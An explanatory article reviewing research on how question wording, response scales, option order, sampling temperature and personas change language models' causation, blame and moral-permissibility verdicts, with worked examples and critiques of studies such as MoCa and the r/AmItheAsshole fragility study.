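# How prompt wording, response scales and personas change language models' blame and causation ratings

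## How a blame or causation rating is obtained from a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one word fragment after another. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested them much as psychologists test volunteers. They give the model a short story in which something goes wrong, ask who caused the outcome, who is to blame or whether an act was permissible, and compare the reply with people's answers. Some want to know whether models share human intuitions, and others hope to use models as cheap stand-ins for human participants. Both groups assume that the reply depends on the story, but it can also change when the researcher alters only the wording, the answer options, their order or the character the prompt assigns to the model.

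Psychologists call the story being judged a vignette. A verdict is the recorded answer, such as "yes", "at fault" or 5 out of 7. An elicitation form is one complete way of asking for a verdict, made up of the question wording, the options and their order, the scale and the instructions. An agreement score is any number that measures how closely model verdicts match human ones. Researchers have tested moral verdicts (blame, fault, permissibility) far more often than causation ratings, and results for one may not hold for the other.

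### One broken horse, four questions

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of vignettes transcribed from cognitive science papers, includes this example. A merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is on it when Billy climbs up without permission, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. The question is whether Billy caused the horse to break. People tend to say yes because he broke a rule and Suzy did not, even though her weight was as necessary as his.

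That is a causation question, and a researcher could ask three others about the same horse. Responsibility concerns whether Billy has to answer for the damage, which depends on factors such as his control over his actions and what he could have foreseen. Blame concerns how much reproach he deserves. If he climbed up to catch Suzy as she slipped, he may be responsible but deserve little blame. Permissibility concerns whether the act itself, climbing on, was right, which one can settle even if the horse holds.

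*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates causation, responsibility and blame, following older psychological theories of blame. In these theories, causing an outcome does not by itself make someone responsible, being responsible does not by itself make them blameworthy, and an excuse can lower blame without lowering responsibility. People's ratings of causation and blame can still rise together. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), human participants rated causality, blame and foreseeability separately for stories in which a person and an AI system jointly bring about a hack. When the AI had medium agency, participants gave higher ratings on all three to whichever party did the hacking.

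Whether models' ratings agree with people's can depend on which question a researcher asks. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models and people three responsibility questions about one healthcare vignette, on a 5-point scale. The average ratings were almost identical for responsibility for the behaviour (4.43 for models, 4.42 for people), but models gave lower ratings than people for responsibility for the disease (3.76 against 3.94) and for deprivation (3.37 against 3.56). The lower ratings came from the models without a reasoning step. The reasoning models did not differ significantly from people on any of the three questions.

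### Two ways to read the answer

Suppose the researcher chooses the causation question and tells the model to answer yes or no. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It doesn't store a rating, so the researcher has to derive a verdict from these probabilities.

One way is to read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly and rescale them so that they add up to one:

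m = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.33 to "Yes" and 0.27 to "No", then m = 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.55. The rescaling discards the remaining 0.40, which the model assigns to other openings, perhaps "Billy" or "Both".

The other way is to record the model's written answer. Nie and colleagues had to do this with GPT-4 and other chat models whose interfaces gave no token probabilities. They told these models that "not sure" was an acceptable reply, then recorded "Yes" as m = 1, "No" as m = 0 and "not sure" as m = 0.5. This method loses differences in probability, because a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.99 will both usually print "Yes" and count as fully certain. Nie and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their results for chat models with those for the older models, whose probabilities they could read.

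### Temperature and the noise floor

Written answers also depend on a lottery. The software draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting named temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest token. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i and T the temperature, the chance of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and as T approaches zero the software always takes the top token. If the choice is only between "Yes" and "No", an m of 0.55 at T = 1 becomes about 0.58 at T = 0.6, which is still close to even, and an m of 0.95 becomes about 0.99.

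Two runs of the identical prompt give different verdicts with probability 2m(1 − m). For the model at 0.55, that is almost half the time at both T = 1 and T = 0.6. For the model at 0.95, it is 9.5% of the time at T = 1 and about 1.5% at T = 0.6. The average of this quantity over a set of vignettes is the noise floor, the share of verdicts that change when the researcher changes nothing. Any flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the form or text changes but the facts stay the same, needs to be reported with the noise floor. If 12 verdicts in 100 flip under a new wording and 10 flip on a plain rerun, the wording has had very little effect.

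Researchers cannot always lower a model's temperature to make its answers less random. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), a study of verdicts about who is at fault in a personal story, used a temperature of 0.6 for three open models, as their developers recommend, and the default for GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that accepts no temperature setting. Repeated runs are the only way to measure how much such a model's answers vary by chance.

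Nie and colleagues drew ten responses at a high temperature for a few stories. They were surprised to get the same response every time, and from then on generated one response per story. Ten identical answers don't rule out variation, since a model that would answer "No" one time in five still gives ten straight "Yes" answers about one time in nine. The check also covered only a few stories, and reruns would differ most on close cases.

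### MoCa's stories and its human baseline

MoCa holds 144 causal stories from 20 papers and 62 moral stories from 4 papers. The causal stories vary factors that psychologists already knew to matter, such as whether someone broke a rule, acted or failed to act, or knew what might follow. The moral stories are trolley-type dilemmas in which someone can harm a few people to save more, and the question is whether the act is morally permissible. Nie and colleagues chose some of the causal stories in pairs for which the original experiments had found a marked shift in human judgment. They used all the moral stories from the four papers, and the human answers to those were unevenly split.

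To collect human answers, the researchers recruited native English speakers from the United States and Britain through the survey platform Prolific. Each person read five or six stories, one at a time, and answered yes or no to each. The researchers discarded answers from people who had spent too little time on them and kept 25 per story, or 5,150 in all. A story counts as "yes" if more than 60% of its answers were yes, "no" if fewer than 40% were, and "ambiguous" otherwise. Of the causal stories, 48 are yes, 50 no and 46 ambiguous. Of the moral stories, 23 are yes, 10 no and 29 ambiguous.

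With 25 answers per story, a story is classed as ambiguous if 10 to 15 people say yes. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult reasoning tests that reuses the MoCa causal stories, gives an example at the edge of this band. Two colleagues arrive together and set off a motion detector that either would have triggered alone. Fifteen people said that one of them caused it to go off and ten said he did not, so one more yes would have moved the story out of the ambiguous class. If the true share of yes answers in the population is 60%, samples of 25 people will typically miss it by about ten percentage points in either direction, which is half the width of the band. The human labels are therefore noisy too, and a fresh group of 25 would change some of them.

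### Scoring one story

MoCa sorts the model's m into the same three classes as the human answers, using the same cut-offs. Its main agreement score is the share of stories on which the two classes match. In the broken horse example, if 20 of 25 people said yes, the human share is h = 0.80 and the human label is "yes". (The 20 of 25 and the model's 0.55 are invented for illustration.)

| What the researcher records | m | Class | Match with "yes"? | Distance from h |
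|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled probabilities | 0.55 | ambiguous | no | 0.25 |
| Written "Yes" | 1 | yes | yes | 0.20 |
| Written "not sure" | 0.5 | ambiguous | no | 0.30 |
| Written "No" | 0 | no | no | 0.80 |

The first two rows can come from the same model with the same prompt. The model fails on this story when the researcher reads its probabilities for the two words, but passes a little over half the time when it writes one of them.

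Nie and colleagues also report mean absolute error and AUC (area under the curve). Mean absolute error is the average of the last column over all K stories, (1/K) Σ |m_k − h_k|, so lower is better. AUC leaves out the ambiguous stories and is the chance that a randomly picked "yes" story has a higher m than a randomly picked "no" story, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5.

These measures can disagree. On the causal stories, Alpaca-7B, a small model, had the lowest mean absolute error of any model (0.28), but its AUC was 0.51 and its agreement was 32.3%. A model that gave a rating near 0.5 for every story would score about the same, because its ratings would never be far from the human share but wouldn't show which stories people answer with yes.

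### GPT-4's scores in 2023

GPT-4 had the highest three-way agreement on both tasks, at 43.1% on the causal stories and 41.9% on the moral ones. Newer models have long since replaced it, but its scores still show why it helps to compare agreement with chance. Random guessing among three classes would match a third of the time. Nie and colleagues report a margin of error of 5.9 points for the causal score, which puts its whole range above a third, and 8.9 points for the moral score, whose range extends slightly below a third.

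Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Answering "no" to every causal story would match 50 of 144 (34.7%), and answering "ambiguous" to every moral story would match 29 of 62 (46.8%), which is higher than GPT-4's agreement. A chat model that always answers yes or no cannot match any ambiguous story, so its agreement can be at most 68.1% on the causal set and 53.2% on the moral set. GPT-4's AUC was 0.61 on the causal stories and 0.74 on the moral ones, so it separated the clear moral cases fairly well even though its three-way agreement on the moral set was lower than a constant answer's.

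Kazemi and colleagues report a breakdown of errors that would explain such a pattern, though for a later model and only for causation. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 142 of the MoCa causal stories with three permitted answers, "Yes", "No" and "Ambiguous", and the model got 45% right. It was wrong on 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories, 24 of the 49 "no" stories and 10 of the 48 "yes" stories. Most of its errors were failures to predict that people would be split, and much of the rest came from naming a cause where most people saw none. Extra reasoning did not obviously help, since GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 54.0% on a task that combines these stories with 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes.

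"Ambiguous" means different things for humans and chat models, and better models would not remove this difficulty. The human label means that 25 people disagreed, though each may have been quite sure, while the model's label means that a single reply was "not sure". Kazemi and colleagues made the two comparable by telling the model to give the answer that most people would give, and to reply "Ambiguous" if it expected a roughly even split. This changes the task, because the model now predicts a survey result instead of giving its own verdict about Billy.

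### Where the form could have been different

MoCa's figures come from particular prompt forms, and the researchers could have chosen others at almost every step. They had to decide whether to ask for the model's own verdict or a typical person's, whether to offer a third option, which option to print first, whether to ask for the verdict before or after a reason, and whether to add a line saying who the model is. With two alternatives for each, these five decisions alone give 32 prompt forms for the broken horse story, without any change to the story itself.

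Some of the original psychology experiments measured degrees of causation instead of asking a yes/no question. In one, participants rated to what extent X caused Y, from "not at all" to "totally", and Nie and colleagues changed this to "Did X cause Y". In another of their sources, mean causal ratings rose from 3.37 when an event was normal to 5.61 when it was abnormal. A yes/no question would show this difference only to the extent that people changed their answers from "no" to "yes".

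The causal task in BIG-Bench Hard, an earlier reasoning test, has 187 yes/no questions. The samples in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) show that its prompts begin by asking how "a typical person" would answer. The labels have no ambiguous class, so a 51 to 49 vote and a unanimous one get the same label, as *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) points out. This helps to explain why the average person scores only 69.60% on the task. A model that beats that average is good at predicting majority answers, but this is a less impressive result than it may seem, because people lose points for sincerely holding a minority view.

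Which person the question names also matters. Kazemi and colleagues describe a story in which some emails are deleted if two employees log in at once. Alice has permission to log in that morning and Zoe does not. People tend to say that Zoe caused the deletion and Alice did not. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that Alice did, because her login was one of the two needed. By the same logic, "Did Suzy cause the horse to break?" would be a harder test of a model than the question about Billy, although the facts are identical.

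Blame ratings are also obtained in other formats. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used negligence stories and elicited agreement with two statements, one about blame and one about punishment. It averaged the scores within each vignette and then across all V vignettes, Blame = (1/V) Σ_v S̄_v. The fault study with GPT-5 mini used the labels of a Reddit forum, YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole"). Its prompt defined the verdict as YTA if the narrator alone or everybody was at fault, and NTA if the narrator was not at fault or nobody was. If Billy told the story, the verdict would therefore be YTA whether the model held both children at fault or Billy alone.

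That prompt also told the model to put the label on the first line and a one-sentence reason after it, so the reason could not influence the verdict. The prompt must also list the options in some order, and Oh and Demberg report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the presentation of the options had confounded earlier findings on moral verdicts. In some conditions, the fault study added a persona instruction, which told the model that it was a person, a man or a woman from one of 19 cultures and should answer from that point of view. Nie and colleagues also tried personas, which changed agreement far more on the moral stories than on the causal ones.

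## Rewording the story or the question

A researcher can reword the broken horse vignette by adding an irrelevant detail, such as that the day was warm, or by having Billy narrate the same events himself. She can also leave the story alone and ask whether Billy is to blame for the damage instead of whether he caused it. The remark about the weather should not change the answer. It is harder to say whether the answer should stay the same when the question switches from causation to blame, or when Billy is the narrator, because his own account may sound like an excuse.

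### Eleven edits to 2,939 dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how changes to a story affect models' moral verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the posts date from January to March 2025, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited versions of each post. Two reviewers read 100 of the edited stories and agreed that every one kept the core conflict, and 94% passed all five of their checks.

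Four models judged the stories: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The models judged every original story three times, and the most common answer became the reference verdict for counting flips. They judged each edited version once, which produced 129,156 verdicts.

| Family | Edit | Flip rate |
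|---|---|---|
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Surface | Remove one sentence | 7.9% |
| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Narrator | First person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Narrator | Third person | 27.3% |
| Persuasion | Other people support the narrator | 9.1% |
| Persuasion | The narrator admits doubt | 10.5% |
| Persuasion | The other party has behaved this way before | 10.6% |
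| Persuasion | The narrator claims to be in the right | 11.0% |
| Persuasion | Other people criticise the narrator | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | The narrator has behaved this way before | 12.1% |

The average is 7.5% for surface edits, 24.3% for narrator changes and 10.8% for persuasion cues.

### Surface edits against the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little more than a plain rerun, because 7.5% lies within a noise floor of 4% to 13%, depending on the model. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because their noise floor is the share of stories on which three identical runs were not unanimous, and three runs have more chances to disagree than two. When a model is divided between two verdicts, three runs disagree with probability 3m(1 − m), compared with the 2m(1 − m) already given for two runs. Dividing their floor by 1.5 therefore gives roughly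 the share of verdicts that would change on a single rerun.

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Not unanimous in three runs | Implied change on one rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 8.9% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after a surface edit almost three times as often as chance would explain, while DeepSeek did so no more often than chance. GPT-4.1, the most repeatable of the four models, therefore gives the clearest sign that surface edits matter a little. Averaging the models hides this because DeepSeek's randomness raises the combined rate of changes expected by chance.

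Some of the surface edits may also have changed information relevant to the verdict. In one story about body image, the edit removed the opening sentence, in which the narrator gives her height, age and weight. A reader could reasonably think those facts affect who was unkind to whom. Adding that the weather was unusually warm for the season is a cleaner test, and edits of that type flipped 8.1% of verdicts.

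### A new narrator

Changing the narrator had a far larger effect than the surface edits. One version kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?". The other told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". About 38% of the dilemmas kept their verdicts through the surface edits but flipped under a change of narrator. Two different models given the same original story disagreed 29.2% of the time on average, and retelling a story in the third person changed a single model's verdict almost as often.

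After a narrator change, the models also blamed one party alone less often and more often said that everyone or no one was at fault. Random flipping would not by itself produce this shift.

It is less clear what the models responded to, because each retelling changed several things at once. In one example the original narrator, writing in a rush, says that an ex "gave me his old gaming chair". The third-person version uses "their partner" and "the main person", and loses the slang, the partner's sex and the plain statement that the pair are no longer together. The first-person version replaces "AITA for…?" with "Am I at fault for…?", which changes the question as well as the style, since "asshole" is arguably more about character than "at fault" is. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tailored the evaluation prompts to the way each story was presented, so the 24.3% measures the joint effect of narrator,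 register and question wording. They accept that even a rewrite meant to preserve content can subtly alter how much agency or intention a story implies.

### Cues that take a side

The persuasion edits add a remark that favours or hurts the narrator, and the verdicts mostly shifted in the intended direction. Remarks that other people had criticised the narrator caused the largest shift, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The narrator's claim to have done nothing wrong was meant to lower that share but raised it by 1.9 points.

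In one of the stories, a man's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to talk her out of it, and she feels judged. The original post ended with him asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models blamed no one, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. When his question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation described him as "paternalistic".

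The new ending changes nothing he did in the kitchen, so it should matter little to whether he was wrong to press her about the tea. But his certainty is some evidence that he is the one behaving badly in the relationship, and a person who reads the post might well hold it against him. Remarks about what he has done before would be better evidence. So a changed verdict after a persuasion cue doesn't count against a model the way a changed verdict after a remark about the weather does.

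A flip from "no one" to "the narrator" changes whether the narrator is at fault, but a flip from "the other party" to "no one" does not. Across all 11 edits, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was at fault, which amounts to about 7% of all verdicts. The share of flips that did so differed widely between models, at 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen.

### Predicting which verdicts will flip

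Some stories are close calls for a model even before anyone edits them. To find them, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 200 stories and asked each model for 15 verdicts on the unedited text. They then computed the normalized entropy, a measure of how widely the verdicts spread:

NE = −(1 / log K) Σ_k p_k log p_k

Here K is the number of possible verdicts (five), and p_k is the share of the 15 runs that gave verdict k. The value is 0 if all 15 verdicts are the same and 1 if each of the five verdicts appears three times. A 14 to 1 split gives 0.15, and a 12 to 3 split gives 0.31. The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek, so GPT-4.1 must have given the same verdict all 15 times on most stories.

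To test whether entropy predicts flips, the researchers computed entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against the verdict from run 1. If they had used run 1 for both, an unusual verdict in that run would have raised both the entropy and the number of flips, which alone could produce a correlation. The correlation between entropy and flip rate was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek, with the other models in between. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, with no explanation of the difference. A fitted statistical model estimated the chance of a flip at 15% to 25% for stories with an entropy near 0.05 and 35% to 55% for those at 0.4.

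Repeated runs are thus an easy way to find fragile stories before writing any edits, but they miss many. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in flip rates, and one of 0.23 for about a twentieth. Even the stories on which a model was nearly unanimous had a predicted flip rate of 15% or more. A model can give one verdict in every run of a story and the opposite verdict in every run of another version, in which case the entropy is zero for both.

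Verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "everyone at fault" 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other party at fault". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to ambiguity, since a small change to a story where no one clearly broke a rule can move the verdict either way. Base rates also play a part. The forum judges most posters innocent, "other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the reference verdicts, and most flips moved toward it.

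The order of these four rates is more reliable than their sizes. If 55.6% of verdicts flip at a rate of 8.9% and the rest flip at 29.8% or more, the overall rate must be at least about 18%, but the paper reports 12.4%. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of 30.2% for the "no one at fault" verdicts. The two sets of figures cannot both be averages over the same comparisons.

The same researchers also changed the layout of the prompt, which flipped verdicts more often than most of their edits to the story did. A later section covers these layout changes.

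### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Changing only the question can move a moral verdict even further. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it kills one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept the utilitarian answer, the one that saves the most lives, for the lever but not for the push.

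In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not reason step by step before it replies. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their test and then varied the prompt. The original prompt told the model that it knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no with the number of deaths. One variant replaced the question with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?". Another kept "Should I" but described the scene in full instead of naming the trolley problem. Each percentage below comes from 100 replies.

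| Model | Dilemma | "Should I…?", scene named | "Permissible?", scene named | "Should I…?", scene described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Trolley | 14% yes | 99% yes | 100% yes |
| GPT-4o | Footbridge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Trolley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Footbridge | 7% | 92% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Trolley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | Footbridge | 2% | 53% | 71% |

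Most of GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 99% yes answers does not reflect a change of moral view. With the original wording, 21% of its replies were refusals and 48% discussed the dilemma without a clear answer. Himmelreich argues that "Should I…?" sounds like a request for advice in an emergency and sets off the model's safety training, which hides a utilitarian default. But refusals cannot explain the whole rise, because the model was split even when it did answer, with 14 yes and 17 no among the 31 clear answers to the original wording. Changing the key word was also not the only way to raise the rate, because describing the scene gave 100% yes with "Should I" still in place.

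On the footbridge, GPT-4o-mini almost always refused to recommend the push, yet called it permissible 92% of the time. Both answers can be correct, because many acts, such as eating the last biscuit, are permissible without being what one should do. Since nobody should do something impermissible, a model's yes rate for "permissible" ought to be at least as high as its yes rate for "should". For o3-mini it was lower, 53% against 71%, but the scene descriptions also differed. Himmelreich did not run the prompt needed to test this, one that both describes the scene and asks about permissibility. GPT-4o-mini's 92% may also be unreliable, since on the trolley problem it answered "Yes" even to a prompt that reversed the meaning of "Yes" and "No".

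Himmelreich found another source of change by accident. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30.3% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time on 14 March, with the same model version and settings. The drop is too large to be sampling error, which is about seven points either way for 100 replies. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. A noise floor measured within one afternoon would have missed this drift, and a researcher who tests one wording this week and another the next cannot be sure whether the wording or the date caused a difference. Such drift is much too small to explain the jump to 99%, but it could explain many smaller wording effects.

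### Responsible, to blame, at fault

Other studies replace one word of moral judgment with another. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* asked separate responsibility and blame questions about the same characters. In one of its stories, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of the buildings. The platoon leader does, and orders a soldier, who also knows, to fire at it. The model rates how much each of the three should be held responsible and, separately, how much each should be blamed, on a scale of "high", "medium", "low" and "no". The researchers gave 32 models 7,639 such questions in English and Chinese under four prompting strategies, and averaged the results across the strategies.

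The study scored agreement with people by accuracy, which is the share of exact matches, and by rank correlation, which measures whether the model puts a story's characters in the same order as people do. In an invented example, people assign high blame to the platoon leader, medium blame to the soldier and low blame to the general, while a model answers medium, low and no blame. The model's accuracy is zero, but its ranking is perfect.

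Most models had higher accuracy on responsibility but higher rank correlation on blame, meaning they were better at telling who deserved more blame than how much. The researchers suggest that judging the amount requires weighing excuses more finely. They also trained a small language classifier, mBERT, on the human labels. It reached 43.5% accuracy on responsibility but only 31.6% on blame, which supports the idea that blame levels are harder to predict from the text. The best chatbot, Grok-4.3, averaged 58% accuracy across both questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

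The human labels in this comparison come from only two psychology experts, who each labelled every question. They agreed 86.8% of the time, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both gave the same label. Dropping the rest probably removed many of the close calls, where changing a word might matter most.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of five smaller models, whether a character acted intentionally, knew what would happen, or had a duty to prevent it. They then shifted that activity toward more or less of each factor and checked whether the verdict moved as psychological theory predicts. Intention and duty moved both responsibility and blame verdicts in all five models. Foreknowledge moved both in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models, so in some models the choice of word changes which facts affect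 the verdict.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports the largest gap between two such words. Its models matched people almost exactly on whether a patient was responsible for smoking or drinking. When asked in another part of the study whether it was the patient's "own fault" that someone else received the kidney, the 19 model configurations gave ratings 1.16 standard deviations lower than people did, a very large difference. The researchers think the models are sensitive to the word "fault" in a way that people are not.

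But the questions differ in more than that word. The responsibility question was whether the patient was responsible for not being selected, answered on a 5-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The fault question was a conditional statement beginning "If the kidney is given to Patient A because of Patient B's smoking", rated on a 7-point scale of agreement. It also followed a question about who should get the kidney, and the story had changed so that the patient had quit smoking and was unlikely to relapse. Any of these changes could have lowered the models' ratings. Isolating the effect of the word would require asking the same question twice, with only "responsible" and "at fault" exchanged.

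In the study, the effect of adding a fact to the story depended on what the patient was being held responsible for. When the story said that the patient had stopped the habit after the diagnosis, people's ratings of responsibility fell by 0.08 points for the habit itself, 0.33 for the disease and 0.79 for losing the kidney. The models' ratings followed the same pattern, falling by 0.11, 0.46 and 0.89.

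### Causation under rewording

There is far less evidence on causation ratings. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that the models they tested are "quite stable under prompt variation". Philosophers use neuron diagrams to compare theories of causation. In these drawings, circles stand for events, and lines show which events bring about or block others. In the best-known one, A and C both occur. C brings about E through D, and it blocks the route by which A would otherwise have brought about E. Most people say that C caused E and A did not, although E would have happened even without C.

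Vervoort and Nikolaev put 25 such diagrams into words and asked several models whether the last event occurs and what caused it. They took the correct answers from a standard philosophical work when it discussed the diagram. For the other diagrams, they relied on their own judgment and on a definition of cause they built to fit the cases. They tested robustness to rewording on only nine of the diagrams and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini.

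Gemini had answered two of these nine correctly under the original wording, but after the rewording it got one wrong and the other partly wrong. Two changes in nine are compatible with a true flip rate anywhere between about 3% and 60%. For o3-mini, the report lists one wrong and two partly wrong answers after the rewording and notes that the model had answered poorly on the same diagrams before. If that list is complete, o3-mini got the other six right, even though under the original wording it had wrongly said for at least three of them that the last event would not occur. In that case, the rewording improved o3-mini's answers a great deal, so they were not stable. Replacing the letters A and B with invented words such as "Aness" did not change the answers.

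The original prompt used conditionals, such as "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2", while the reworded one said that C occurs "and causes D to occur". The new wording used the word the question asks about and supplied the links that the model was supposed to infer. An improvement after such a change would be weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. A better test would keep the description fixed and vary the question, for example by asking whether C caused E, whether E happened because of C, and whether C was responsible for E.

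Vervoort and Nikolaev tried concrete stories instead of letters with an earlier model, GPT-4. In one, a man dies after drinking coffee that A has poisoned, and B would have poisoned it if A had not. GPT-4 named A's act as the cause, as experts do. It also gave a good answer to a second story, but they point out that it could draw on much published discussion of such cases.

### When a changed verdict is an error

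A flip may not be an error if the edit adds evidence or changes the question, because both verdicts may then be right. If the edit adds nothing relevant, one verdict is better than the other unless the case is evenly balanced. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reviewers checked that the edited stories kept the same core conflict, which doesn't guarantee that a reasonable person would give the same verdict. The study collected no human verdicts on the edited stories, so the models' 24.3% flip rate can't be compared with a rate for people. Only the difference between the two rates would be a sign of fragility peculiar to models.

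In another part of the kidney study, the researchers varied what the patient knew. In one version the patient knew that the habit could cause kidney failure, in another the patient did not know but could easily have found out, and in the third the patient did not know and could not easily have found out. People's ratings of responsibility and fault barely changed across the three versions, but nearly all the model configurations gave much lower ratings in the third. When the story said instead that someone had told the patient the habit was safe, the models' ratings were almost the same whether the source was a person, an AI agent or an unnamed third party.

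The models' ratings shifted in response to the missing information, while people's ratings did not. A researcher who wants to use a model in place of survey participants should count this shift as an error. But in most theories of blame, including those behind the artillery story, responsibility depends partly on what a person could have known. By that standard the human ratings should have shifted too, so a researcher testing whether a model judges well may have to count the shift in the model's favour.

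## Yes/no questions, option labels and option order

Prompts about blame or permissibility often end with "answer yes or no". For several language models, the share of "yes" answers depends on how the question is phrased, which word means approval and which option comes last. All the experiments below tested moral verdicts, and none tested judgments about who caused an outcome.

### Answering "no" both ways round

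Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with two samples of people. The first was a representative sample of 285 Americans, who judged 22 dilemmas that set either self-interest against the greater good or a moral rule against the better overall result. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which either gave advice or played a research participant. The models were more altruistic than people in the self-interest dilemmas. In the moral-rule dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people.

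That second result could reflect a leaning toward inaction or a leaning toward the word "no", because "no" means "do nothing" when the question is whether to act. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that the models still endorsed inaction more than people did, and that all of them except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Asked about the broken horse, such a model might answer "no" to both "Should Billy climb up?" and "Should Billy stay on the ground?".

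People did not show this tendency, but wording still affected their answers. According to a later calculation from the same human data, the share of people choosing an option shifted by about 12 percentage points on average when the phrasing changed. These shifts had no consistent direction, whereas the models' answers moved toward "no".

Option labels can have a similar effect. Researchers had compared models' moral preferences with people's using the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. Oh and Demberg rejected the earlier findings because they found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the models' preferences.

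### What "no" combines

When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", the word "no" expresses the negative verdict and is also the last option on the page. A model could therefore answer "no" too often for three different reasons, and a change in its answers doesn't show which one is responsible. It could prefer the word "no" itself, whatever it means in the question (an answer-word pull). It could prefer the option printed first or last (a position pull). Or it could prefer one verdict even when words, labels and positions are balanced (a verdict attachment).

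Running the prompt again does not separate the three, because all of them recur on every run. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) separates them by varying each one independently. It uses 20 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and the killing of a tyrant, 19 of them taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. The current version covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million replies. Every reply came from a fresh conversation at temperature 1. Some models refused two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

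### The flip pair

Huang's basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one word. The first asks "Do you APPROVE" of the action and the second asks "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p+ be the share of replies that support the action when the question says "approve", which means the share of "yes". Let p− be the share that support it when the question says "oppose", which means the share of "no". Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

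b = p+ − p−

The first number estimates the model's stance on the dilemma after the effects of the answer format cancel out. It runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The second number is the contrast between the two wordings, which is zero if the model treats the two questions as opposites.

Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of Billy climbing on, and "no" 60% of the time when asked whether it opposes this. Then z = −0.10 and b = −0.30. Judged by the first question alone, the model seems fairly opposed to Billy climbing on, but judged by the second, it seems mildly in favour. A negative b means too many "no" answers in total. A model that answered "no" to everything would have b = −1 and z = 0, so its stance would appear perfectly balanced even though its answers carried no information about the dilemma.

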